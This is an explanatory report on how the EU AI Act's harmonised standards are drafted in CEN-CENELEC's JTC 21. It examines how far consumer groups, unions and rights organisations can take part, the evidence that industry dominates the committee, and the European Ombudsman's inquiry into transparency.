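# Civil society in the drafting of the EU AI Act's harmonised standards

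## How the standards are written and where civil society takes part

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and systems that serve as safety parts of regulated products. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep logs, explain the system to the organisations that use it, make human oversight possible, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act states these duties in general terms and does not specify which measure of bias to use or what level of accuracy is sufficient.

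Harmonised standards are European standards that private organisations write, at the European Commission's request, to support an EU law. For the AI Act, these organisations are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21. The Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat. CEN-CENELEC describes the committee's task as serving European "market and societal needs" as well as EU law and values.

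Providers do not have to follow these standards, but those that don't must explain what they do instead, as the law professor Ho-Dac (2023) notes in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*. Many will probably follow them anyway because doing so brings a legal advantage. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, the law presumes that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. Article 40 of the Act (*Article 40*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out this "presumption of conformity". In its guidance for providers, the European Commission describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the system then has to disprove conformity.

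People who will never read a technical standard still have a stake in how it treats bias. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their datasets for possible biases and mitigate them, using practices "appropriate" to the system's purpose. Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue in *Standardised bias* that the Act in effect outsources hard questions of value to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, similarly complained that the proposed Act did not define "unwanted bias", so the people drafting the standards would have to.

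### One draft, from request to citation

Every harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, lets the Commission send one, and CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse it. The Commission sent the first AI request in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and replaced it in June 2025 with a version that followed the final law and set a later deadline. The new request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements). A committee under the Regulation gave its opinion on the text, and the Commission consulted the standards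 organisations and the stakeholder bodies that the EU funds, which is the first point at which consumer groups and unions can comment.

The Commission's request requires the standards to help eliminate or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from a system's design. CEN and CENELEC may build on international standards only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose. They must "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection, and report every three months on, among other things, how they secured the "effective participation" of societal stakeholders. But the request sets no quota of seats for these stakeholders and no test for whether their participation is effective.

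Because of the condition on international standards, JTC 21 had to write a new standard for the Act's Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The Commission had examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI inside a company, could serve for that article. It concluded that it could not, because the two texts had different objectives and defined "risk" differently. In the request, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The new standard is prEN 18286, where "pr" marks a draft.

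The drafting happened in Working Group 2, one of five in the committee. People usually join a working group through a national standards body. An engineer, academic or campaigner joins the national mirror committee, which settles the country's position on JTC 21 drafts, and asks the national body for a nomination. ANEC warns newcomers that the work takes a great deal of time and that many organisations will need to hire an expert. European associations can also join directly as "partner" or "liaison" organisations. They may attend, read the working documents, submit technical contributions and comment, but they cannot vote. European Commission officials also attend as observers. There were seven when the Commission answered questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They explain the law and warn of problems early, but do not draft. The public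 cannot see the working documents, because CEN and CENELEC rules restrict them to the bodies that take part. Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on its text on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The enquiry, the public comment stage, ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National bodies had twelve weeks to vote on the draft and send comments. Another 17 organisations with partner or liaison status could comment but not vote, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone else may comment too, but the national bodies manage these consultations, according to the JTC 21 secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). National opinions are also formed and votes decided within the national bodies, according to CEN-CENELEC's guide to cooperation with outside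 organisations. A group that wants to influence the vote, and not just the wording, therefore has to win over mirror committees country by country. According to the Commission, the EU-funded stakeholder organisations regard their patchy presence at national level as a handicap.

In the ordinary procedure, the working group then works through the comments, and the national bodies adopt or reject the final text in a formal vote. For the quality management standard, that vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which listed publication for August. The vote might not have been needed, because CEN and CENELEC had decided in October 2025 that key AI standards could go straight from a positive enquiry to publication. In that case, the committee will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's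 *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This is a serious change for groups without a vote, since comments are their main means of influence at this stage. Even if a consumer organisation persuaded everybody that a clause was wrong, the clause could still be published unamended.

Under the plan in CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a milder form of the shortcut will apply to all European standards from the first quarter of 2027. A positive enquiry will lead directly to publication if the committee has considered the comments and agreed on no technical changes. If it agrees on technical changes, a formal vote will follow.

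A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no legal force until the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal, which begins the presumption of conformity. For the AI Act, the Commission has chosen to assess standards with staff from its AI Office and its research centre instead of outside consultants. According to their checklist, a standard should fit the legislation, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain tests that others can reproduce. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence of the company that makes it. If the Commission is not satisfied, it can withhold citation, and Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt "common specifications" of its own. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286:2026 as published and the other main standards for the Act as still in development.

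After a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament may lodge a formal objection if they think it does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then maintains, restricts or withdraws the citation. A trade union or digital rights group cannot lodge an objection itself and would have to convince a government or the Parliament to do so.

### The groups and their standing

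Four organisations have a special status under Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012 (not to be confused with Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses). ANEC represents consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) workers, ECOS environmental interests, and Small Business Standards (SBS) small firms. According to ANEC, this status allows it to send a representative to any CEN-CENELEC committee or working group and to give an opinion on the adoption of standards. KAN (2021), a German body that deals with occupational safety in standardisation, stresses that the Regulation grants these organisations no voting rights.

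The EU funds much of these four organisations' work. According to the Commission, the average yearly grants are €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. The grants cover all their standardisation work, from toys to construction products, so only part of the money goes to work on AI. SBS represents small companies, which matters for any count of "civil society".

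The four organisations take part in JTC 21 in different ways. SBS has no vote, but it convenes Working Group 2, which does some of the most important drafting, on risk management, conformity assessment and quality management. ANEC has experts in every working group. In April 2025 it added an AI task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, with money from the foundation-backed European AI & Society Fund. ETUC joins the technical discussions of several groups. ECOS seems mostly to monitor the work, going by the Commission's description.

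SBS and ETUC also started the committee's inclusiveness task group, in January 2023, to widen participation. It began under Working Group 2 and later moved to Working Group 1, the committee's strategic advisory group, because its subject concerned all the working groups. ETUC has led it from the start. Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC was its only chair until Cezara Popovici of ANEC joined him as co-chair, which ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) announced in April 2025. The group meets monthly. In CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, its members define inclusiveness as effective participation by everyone with an interest and due consideration of their views. The group has no power over the content of a draft, but it produces recommendations, indicators that working groups can use to judge their own practice, and a public newsletter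 that had about 500 subscribers by the time of the Ombudsman's inquiry.

Besides the four, the Commission names 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as active participants in the drafting. 5Rights works on children's rights online, and Algorithm Audit is a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. Equinet is the network of Europe's national equality bodies, which are public institutions, so it is only loosely part of civil society.

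BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, takes part indirectly, by supporting and publishing with its sister organisation ANEC, which supplies the experts in the working groups. BEUC ran a project on AI standards with ANEC. BEUC's *The role of standards in artificial intelligence (AI) and future EU digital* presents the project as an attempt to improve civil society's part in the process.

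EDRi, the European Digital Rights network, commented from outside the drafting process. *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU's Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper by ANEC, EDRi and the European Disability Forum (EDF), sets out its demands. The Commission does not name EDRi among the groups that helped to draft the standards, but that list gives only examples, and the committee's register does not show experts' employers. Somebody from an EDRi member may therefore have sat in a national delegation. There is no sign that EDRi itself had a seat, so its criticism should not count as a participant's testimony.

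### Why fundamental rights made this case new

Since 1985, the EU has kept much of its product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. Those requirements mainly protected health and safety. The AI Act adds fundamental rights, which Ho-Dac calls unprecedented in this family of laws. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* observes that the Act differs from the General Data Protection Regulation and its successors by borrowing from product safety rules.

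Rights are harder to standardise than electrical insulation. Davis and Schmidt point out that bias and fairness depend heavily on context, and that experts dispute both concepts. A standard that tries to cover every use may be too vague to guide anyone, while a precise one may not suit the variety of systems and social values. They also see a problem of legitimacy. Standards bodies can either decide the value questions themselves, arguably without a mandate, or seek consensus among parties with opposed interests, which may be impossible while the science is unsettled.

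Ho-Dac thinks that standards should deal with rights. If the Act treats violations of rights as a risk that providers must reduce, she argues, the standards that support it have to reflect this, and they can teach engineers what rights require. In their joint paper, *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), ANEC and BEUC ask the EU to amend Regulation 1025/2012 so that standards may not define ethical values or fundamental rights. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a standard could reflect a right without defining it. But the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because choosing the measure by which a hiring system counts as unbiased partly defines equal treatment.

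This is why the committee's make-up became a political issue, and why the duty to gather expertise on rights matters. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026) announced only on 19 January 2026 that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights would contribute to JTC 21, three days before the enquiry on the quality management standard closed.

### Two court rulings

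Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice weaken the argument that standards are a private matter. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. It also held that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that the final drafts comply before it publishes their references.

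The Commission has since changed how it describes its role. In a January 2025 reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, the European Commission (2025) wrote of CEN and CENELEC that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the Ombudsman, citing the ruling. In its answer to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted the duty of detailed monitoring but still regarded the technical content as the standards organisations' responsibility.

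The second case, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (2024), concerned access to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC sell through the national bodies. The Court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing these standards because their legal effects make them part of EU law. It is unsettled whether the ruling also covers documents from the drafting of the AI Act's standards. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas and minutes. In April 2026 the Ombudsman wrote to the Commission's president that the Court had taken no position on such documents or on lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 25 November 2026 she found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards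 organisations for more transparency.

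## What the participants report: interviews, position papers and newsletters

JTC 21 keeps its drafts and minutes within the committee, so outsiders learn about its work mainly from the people who take part. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made an early attempt to collect their accounts in *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper published in March 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation. The institute interviewed members of JTC 21's working groups, most of them technologists, and people from civil society organisations. It also held a workshop for organisations with expertise relevant to the Act.

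The institute calls its own research inconclusive. Most of JTC 21's experts are not publicly named, which made it hard to find interviewees, and few workshop participants knew enough about standards to contribute much. The paper's author was also not a neutral observer, having belonged to ETUC's AI task force and once applied unsuccessfully for liaison status for a student-led group.

### The barriers in 2023

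Organisations outside the committee named time as an obstacle more often than anything else. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC, estimated that work on each standard took two to ten hours a month. He and David Filip, who convened a working group on AI trustworthiness at the International Organization for Standardization, said a standard takes two to five years, and closer to five in a new field like AI. Experts also have to attend consistently, because those who join late or miss meetings lose the standing they need to influence the text. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC described national consumer organisations that missed meetings, lost their good standing under the national body's rules and then had their contributions disregarded. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress found that a newcomer could struggle to follow the discussion after missing one meeting, and called the jargon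 "a real barrier".

The entry conditions kept other groups out. A liaison organisation needs member organisations in at least four CEN-CENELEC countries, and fewer than a quarter of the outside groups the institute surveyed met this condition. An Annex III organisation needs mandates from two-thirds of EU member states, and none of the groups had them. But some groups were not interested. Giovannini asked a coalition of fifteen organisations working on AI policy how to reword the Act's vaguer requirements, and received no feedback.

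The interviewees agreed that company employees greatly outnumber everyone else. Filip said this was because few other organisations can pay people to do standards work full time. The worst examples of industry dominance came from other committees. ANEC had gathered evidence from burns hospitals that the usual surface temperatures of household appliances were unsafe, but industry experts still preferred to write those temperatures into an international standard. For a European standard on lifts, manufacturers chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for visually impaired people, and the Commission declined to cite the standard. The institute added that nothing suggested JTC 21 was putting industry practice ahead of evidence in this way at the time.

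Saint-Aubin also recalled commenting on a 60-page standard and finding ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini remembered six years of work that changed one line. Filip said that even industry experts are "lucky" to see one to three of their own lines in a final text, which makes these stories less damning.

Interviewees also described a problem that more seats for civil society would not solve. Ansgar Koene, a British delegate, said that the working groups "dance around" phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because their members feel they have no right to decide what these mean. James Davenport, another British delegate, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. No UK or EU law specifies whether the shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women, match the pool of applicants or follow some other pattern. He did not think it would help to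 bring in civil society to interpret such provisions when lawmakers had not done so themselves. The experts planned instead to write standards about procedures and documents. A rights group that joined the committee to argue about how much bias is acceptable might therefore have found that the committee did not plan to decide that question.

The institute made three proposals for wider participation. It asked the EU to add categories to Annex III, such as privacy or education, and to fund them. It wanted more civil society experts to receive grants from StandICT, an EU-funded programme that pays for experts' time and travel. It also suggested a central hub to train newcomers and represent groups that cannot attend every meeting. The institute doubted that participation alone would settle the legal questions, so it also recommended common specifications from the Commission and a benchmarking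 institute. In January 2026 Annex III still covered the same four interests.

### Allegations from inside the committee

A harsher account, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, followed in January 2025. The group's researchers interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation. Those named included Camille Dornier, who had recently left BEUC, Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), and JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben. Several others spoke anonymously. The group took its complaint to the Ombudsman six months later, so the report presents one side of a dispute. It includes replies from the Commission but none from the companies the group accuses.

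The best-known allegation is that one company can promote its position through several national delegations. Dornier said that a company with branches across the EU can join the national standards body in each of those countries, pay the fees and ask for a place in each delegation. Working groups decide by consensus, and in meetings people hear only a speaker's name and country. An unnamed expert described people from seven countries backing similar opinions, which looked like agreement until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Dornier had seen a milder version, in which an expert defended a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Shrishak spoke only hypothetically, saying he would send his best people to Germany and France and echo the position elsewhere.

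The same tactic could affect votes, which national delegations cast. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present and keep to the position that the national committee agreed. One unnamed expert thought this still left room for influence: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

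The claim about consultants is weaker. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, and Corporate Europe Observatory found several from Deloitte and from Ernst & Young in the committee. Its sources "suggested" that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where they have no office, but nobody named a client or a country. The lack of a disclosure requirement is a gap in the rules, but the interviews do not establish that companies exploit it.

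Shrishak described a less visible advantage that companies have. Work on a standard often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy on, say, risk management can submit it, while a consumer group rarely has such a document ready. Others then debate a text that the company already follows, and the closer the standard stays to it, the less the company will spend on compliance. This is not improper, and a committee short of drafts may welcome the contribution.

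Newcomers can also struggle to get access to documents. Someone at a non-profit said it had taken them nine months, while others in the room had two decades of experience. This is one person's account, and because the organisation is not named, it is impossible to tell whether a national body, CEN-CENELEC or the non-profit's own application caused the delay. Annex III organisations have a right to the working documents.

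The complaint about ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has the best support. CEN and CENELEC adopt many standards from these two bodies, whose joint AI committee is SC 42. Interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts at JTC 21 would announce plans to discuss a file in SC 42, which excluded anyone who could not join that committee. Dornier pointed out that Annex III organisations have no automatic seat at ISO/IEC and would need to double their resources to use one.

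ETUC later confirmed the point about seats in its slides for CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation to committee officers. None of the contributors to ETUC's inclusiveness newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney in person, so they had to work from the meeting documents. At the time, ISO/IEC was leading work on a standard for AI system logging, a subject the Commission's request covers. BEUC and ANEC add that Annex III organisations often cannot comment on whether an international standard suits Europe because they have no access to its text.

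Civil society does have some access to ISO, though. Filip told the Ada Lovelace Institute that Saint-Aubin had helped plan the ISO working group's programme and drawn the group's attention to decent work, one of the UN's development goals. Campaigners can also reach ISO/IEC through a national body, as ANEC advises.

Hallensleben's account is perhaps the most useful, because as chair he had little to gain from criticising the process. He said on the record that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can", and that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones. He did not endorse the allegations about coordinated delegations or hidden clients.

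### Grants and workloads

In its slides, ETUC describes the business model of standardisation as "pay to play". A company gets its money back because it needs the standards to sell its products, whereas a union or consumer group earns nothing from them. Before ETUC joins a technical committee, it asks, among other things, whether it can afford the work for several years.

According to the European Commission, its grants offset most of the costs that the four Annex III organisations face, and they grew between 2015 and 2023. The complaint could still be valid, because a grant can cover an organisation's current work but not the additional work it would like to do.

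ANEC estimated in 2024 that an organisation would "easily" need three full-time AI experts to follow the AI Act's standards alone. If each cost €100,000 a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, the three would take up about a fifth of ANEC's yearly €1.37 million and four-fifths of ETUC's €366,000. Saint-Aubin's 2023 estimate implies much less work, since even ten standards at ten hours a month each would not fill one full-time job. The two estimates may cover different work, as ANEC counted the weekly meetings of five working groups and their subgroups, plus the hours spent reading and commenting.

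ETUC is stretched on either figure. Its secretariat has 3.6 full-time posts to oversee standards work in all fields, from face masks to wind turbines, and between 14 and 17 experts who sit in technical committees. ANEC has more room because its grant is larger, but it still turned to private foundations to fund its AI work. Saint-Aubin said that even with more funding, ETUC would lack people to send, because national unions do not give AI standards priority.

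### What the organisations want

ANEC has tried both to fill seats and to change the rules. Its project with BEUC, funded by the Mercator Foundation, ran from 2022 to 2024. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* lists the home countries of its AI task force members as Austria, Germany, Cyprus, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Greece, Spain and Italy. The members trained in Brussels for two days in April 2025, met staff from the Commission's AI Office, and were to follow JTC 21's work at national and European level.

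In October 2025 ANEC also presented a checklist for judging whether a draft standard protects fundamental rights, and illustrated the problems with a case from financial services. It intended the checklist for civil society groups commenting at the enquiry stage. That same month, CEN and CENELEC adopted the shortcut from enquiry to publication, which put the value of such comments in doubt. Some experts in the working groups objected to the shortcut, and the chair drew up a plan meant to take account of their concerns.

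In their joint paper of January 2024, ANEC and BEUC set out the rule changes they want, which include renaming Regulation 1025/2012 the "Standardisation Governance Act". The law professor Hans Micklitz had suggested such an act in *The role of standards in artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study that BEUC and ANEC commissioned. The two organisations do not want harmonised standards to cover ethical values, fundamental rights, religion, ideology or matters for employers and unions to negotiate. They took this idea from DIN 820-1, a German standard on the principles of standardisation. They also want the Commission's existing Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check draft laws before they are proposed, so that none hands lawmaking to standards organisations.

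Several of their demands answer the allegations in the interviews directly:

- The Commission could require that a standard be drafted only in Europe. If ISO or IEC led the work, Annex III organisations would automatically have a place.
- A new Standardisation Scrutiny Board, with lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers, would assess each draft and publish its reasons. It could give a negative assessment if one company had carried too much weight in the drafting.
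- National bodies would publish the names of the organisations in their mirror committees and let civil society take part free of charge, possibly with money from a fund that industry pays into.
- The Commission could name further civil society groups in a standardisation request, and these would get direct access on condition that they contributed actively.

ANEC and BEUC ask for Annex III organisations to have the right to chair any technical body and to appeal at any stage, but they do not ask for a vote. They also want the law to guarantee the right of opinion, which already exists at CEN-CENELEC. This right allows an Annex III organisation to give a favourable or unfavourable opinion on a draft. Every national body sees the opinion while the ballot is open, but it does not count towards the result. ETUC rarely uses the right and describes it in its slides as "nice to have" but with "limited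 teeth".

ANEC's more recent statements are milder. In July 2025 ANEC (2025) told the Commission that it preferred amending the Regulation to fully revising it. A later summary, CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, describes ANEC's aim as strengthening the system rather than overhauling it. ANEC still wants a permanent assessment body inside the Commission and warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness.

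Most of the 200 replies to the Commission's call for views on revising the Regulation came from business associations. ETUC (2025) called this "normal", since standard-setting is mainly by and for business, but insisted that others must be able to take part when a standard affects them. ETUC is firmer on rights. Giorgi accepted that standards are useful for technical detail but told Corporate Europe Observatory that decisions about fundamental rights cannot go to private organisations. She still thought standards could help in discrimination cases by settling who receives the data and who reads the report.

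EDRi objects to standards bodies deciding questions of fundamental rights, whoever sits on them. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, which EDRi co-wrote while the Act was still a proposal, argues that such questions are beyond these bodies' expertise and remit. It says standards should cover technical performance, documentation and procedures, and leave the interpretation of rights to democratic institutions. It cites the proposed Act's clause on examining data for bias as an example of where standards bodies could end up interpreting rights. The paper also calls for organisations that use AI systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights themselves, because much of the harm depends on where and how a system is used, which its maker cannot fully foresee.

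Many of the technologists in the 2023 interviews would agree with EDRi that a standards committee should not decide such questions. But if the law is vague and the standard does not address them, the company that builds the system decides, as the Ada Lovelace Institute warned. EDRi's position therefore depends on lawmakers writing much more precise requirements, but the final Act still relies on words like "appropriate".

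Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, proposed a solution in 2025. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they would leave standards for compatibility and basic health and safety with the existing organisations. The Commission would preside over common specifications, in a more open process, where a provider's interests conflict with those of the people affected or the subject is politically contested. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not then planning any common specifications for the AI Act.

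### Gains, and the search for a clause

Civil society participants who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory said they were very active in the working groups and were making a positive difference to the protection of rights. Dornier agreed that there was more participation in AI than elsewhere, but wanted to see the votes before judging its effect.

Attendance has grown since 2023, when the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, the AI auditing group ForHumanity. According to ETUC, the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen drew about 200 registered participants. ANEC, ETUC, SBS, Equinet, 5Rights and ForHumanity attended, and people from SaferAI, a non-profit, came as members of national delegations.

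The inclusiveness task group has helped make the committee easier to follow. It published its first newsletter in January 2024, which had more than 250 recipients by February 2025 and about twice as many a year later. The newsletter tells readers which drafts are open for comment, how to get them through a national body, and where a working group needs contributions. The task group's February 2025 webinar, organised with the AI Standards Hub, had over 350 participants, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar*. In Copenhagen the task group also reported on a survey of JTC 21's participants and proposed measures to widen participation. These efforts improved access, but they do not show whether anyone changed a requirement.

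Participants describe influence over the content of other standards. ANEC led the revision of the European safety standards for electrical household appliances, and says its work was essential in making them cover use by children, older people and people with disabilities. Koene chaired a group drafting a standard on algorithmic bias at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a global engineering association. He credited participants without a computing background with the idea for two annexes, on cultural differences and on the law in different countries.

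No public account identifies a clause in JTC 21's drafts that a civil society group won or lost. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June 2025 and sent Working Group 2 joint comments on two drafts, but the outcome is not public. The closest to a documented dispute over wording concerns the definition of risk. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC's definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. JTC 21 did not accept that definition for the Act. The Commission also wanted it rejected, and the expert did not credit any civil society group with the rejection.

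The draft standard on bias may matter more to consumers, given ANEC's complaint about the undefined term "unwanted bias". In December 2025 ETUC's newsletter described the draft as including bias unwanted by the provider and the deployer "according to their specification of the AI system". If that wording survives, companies will have a large say in which bias counts. It is not known whether ANEC's experts opposed the wording, proposed an alternative or accepted it as a compromise.

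Participants could not easily fill these gaps even if they wanted to. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else attended or who employed them, which may be why the story about the shared line manager names no company. Because no company is named, none can rebut the story. The comments on each draft and the committee's answers are also working documents. Someone with access could compare them with the successive drafts to see whose proposals were kept.

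## Membership counts and the Ombudsman's inquiry

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. CEN-CENELEC's online platform has one, but it shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The claim that industry dominates the committee can therefore be tested only against two incomplete counts, which support opposite conclusions.

### The LinkedIn count

Corporate Europe Observatory made the first count for its January 2025 report. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and recorded the people who said they took part. They added people who were clearly described as involved in others' posts, and a few more from conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143 people they identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%).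 The remaining 29 were outside these four groups.

The researchers acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that they could not confirm everyone's membership, though several of their sources thought it looked accurate. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts were registered. If the number was exactly 200 and included all 143 people on the list, the researchers missed 57. Corporations and consultancies would then make up 39% of the committee if none of the 57 came from business, and 68% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but too many people are missing from the list for it to prove a business majority by itself.

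Some kinds of member may well advertise their role more than others, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think so. A consultant can win clients by mentioning standards work on LinkedIn, while a civil servant gains little from it, so consultants could be overrepresented in the count. Company staff could be undercounted if employers that expect criticism prefer them to keep quiet.

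The count gives much less support to the narrower claim that Big Tech dominates. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person in the sample. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for US corporations. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon two and Google at least one. Together, US corporations and Huawei account for about 17 of the 143 people, or 12%. Six others had worked for IBM for a long time, but that does not show they still represent it. If these companies dominate, it is because they are more active than other members or hold better positions.

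### The committee's own questionnaire

The inclusiveness task group launched a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 to measure diversity in JTC 21's working groups. It covered nationality, gender and the interests people represent, among other things. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the committee's experts.

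The questionnaire's results are on CEN-CENELEC's platform, which requires a login. The Commission did not give the response rate, define the categories or give a figure for any single category, and none of this information is public. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the results describe the whole committee or only the people who answered. People who care about inclusiveness may well have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

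A year earlier, the Commission had said the opposite. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The Commission had no official figures at the time, and the member list it could see did not name members' employers, so the statement was probably based on an impression. Only two months separate that answer from the launch of the questionnaire, so different categories or a partial response are more likely to explain the discrepancy than a sudden change in membership.

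The classification of consultants can greatly change the result. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 65 of the 143 people (45%) worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. Counting all 24 consultants as independent would raise that to 89 people (62%), and counting just seven would be enough for a majority. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody outside the committee knows how the questionnaire treated consultants. A self-employed adviser might reasonably tick "independent", but a Deloitte employee would have a weaker case for doing so.

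Small firms are also hard to classify, because SBS represents businesses but has Annex III status. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 companies about the AI Act's standards, and smaller firms also complained of imbalance. A count that groups a start-up with Microsoft under "industry" does not show that disagreement.

### Votes, posts and venues

Even a perfect count of experts would not show who has influence, because the national bodies cast the votes. A few of these bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, and Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three of them.

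Industry made up more than half of the French committee, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part in European work after Brexit, industry had more than half of the seats, and large companies had a quarter of the total. One in five of the 89 British members was an academic, and two came from civil society. The Dutch list included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations, and 30 of its 52 members came from industry.

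These figures are better evidence than the LinkedIn sample because they come from published lists and concern the committees that decide how countries vote. They also suggest that civil society is weakest in those committees, since its share was 9% in the LinkedIn sample but only 4% in France and 2% in Britain. However, the figures cover only three of 34 countries, and the bodies that publish their lists may not be typical.

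Many listed members do little of the work. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. With so few active members, one well-prepared expert from a consumer group or from Microsoft could have a lot of influence, but Microsoft can more easily pay for the expert's time. Another expert, active in JTC 21, recalled being the only European in the room at some meetings.

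The balance seems to tilt further towards companies at ISO and IEC, whose texts JTC 21 often starts from. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Seven of those international standards had a listed editor, and six of the editors came from companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The figures for participation in ISO as a whole come from a 2004 study, which found that industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, academics less than a tenth and NGOs 3%. That study predates SC 42, so the claim that Big Tech has this committee almost to itself is based on what participants say.

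The large companies lost the most revealing dispute on record. According to an expert active in both committees, US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the item. JTC 21 still decided to go through the text line by line and depart from it wherever European law required. The Commission's opposition to the international standard probably mattered more than anything civil society did, but the committee would have adopted the text if Big Tech had fully controlled it.

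Organisations other than large companies also hold some important posts. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that convenors have significant power at SC 42 because they determine whether a working group has reached consensus. The same should be true of SBS, which convenes JTC 21's Working Group 2. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, but this post gives it less influence because the group does not draft standards.

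Critics have also objected to company support for the committee's plenaries, where national delegations meet to make strategic decisions. In February 2024, Microsoft and NSAI, the Irish standards body, hosted one in Microsoft's Dublin office. Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November, and academics and civil society criticised this on LinkedIn. When asked about Dublin, the European Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the next plenary took place at a university in Bath.

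That answer is reasonable about the building, but it does not address the company's relationship with the national body, whose delegation a Microsoft employee also heads. Still, no public account links the venue or the sponsorship to a particular decision.

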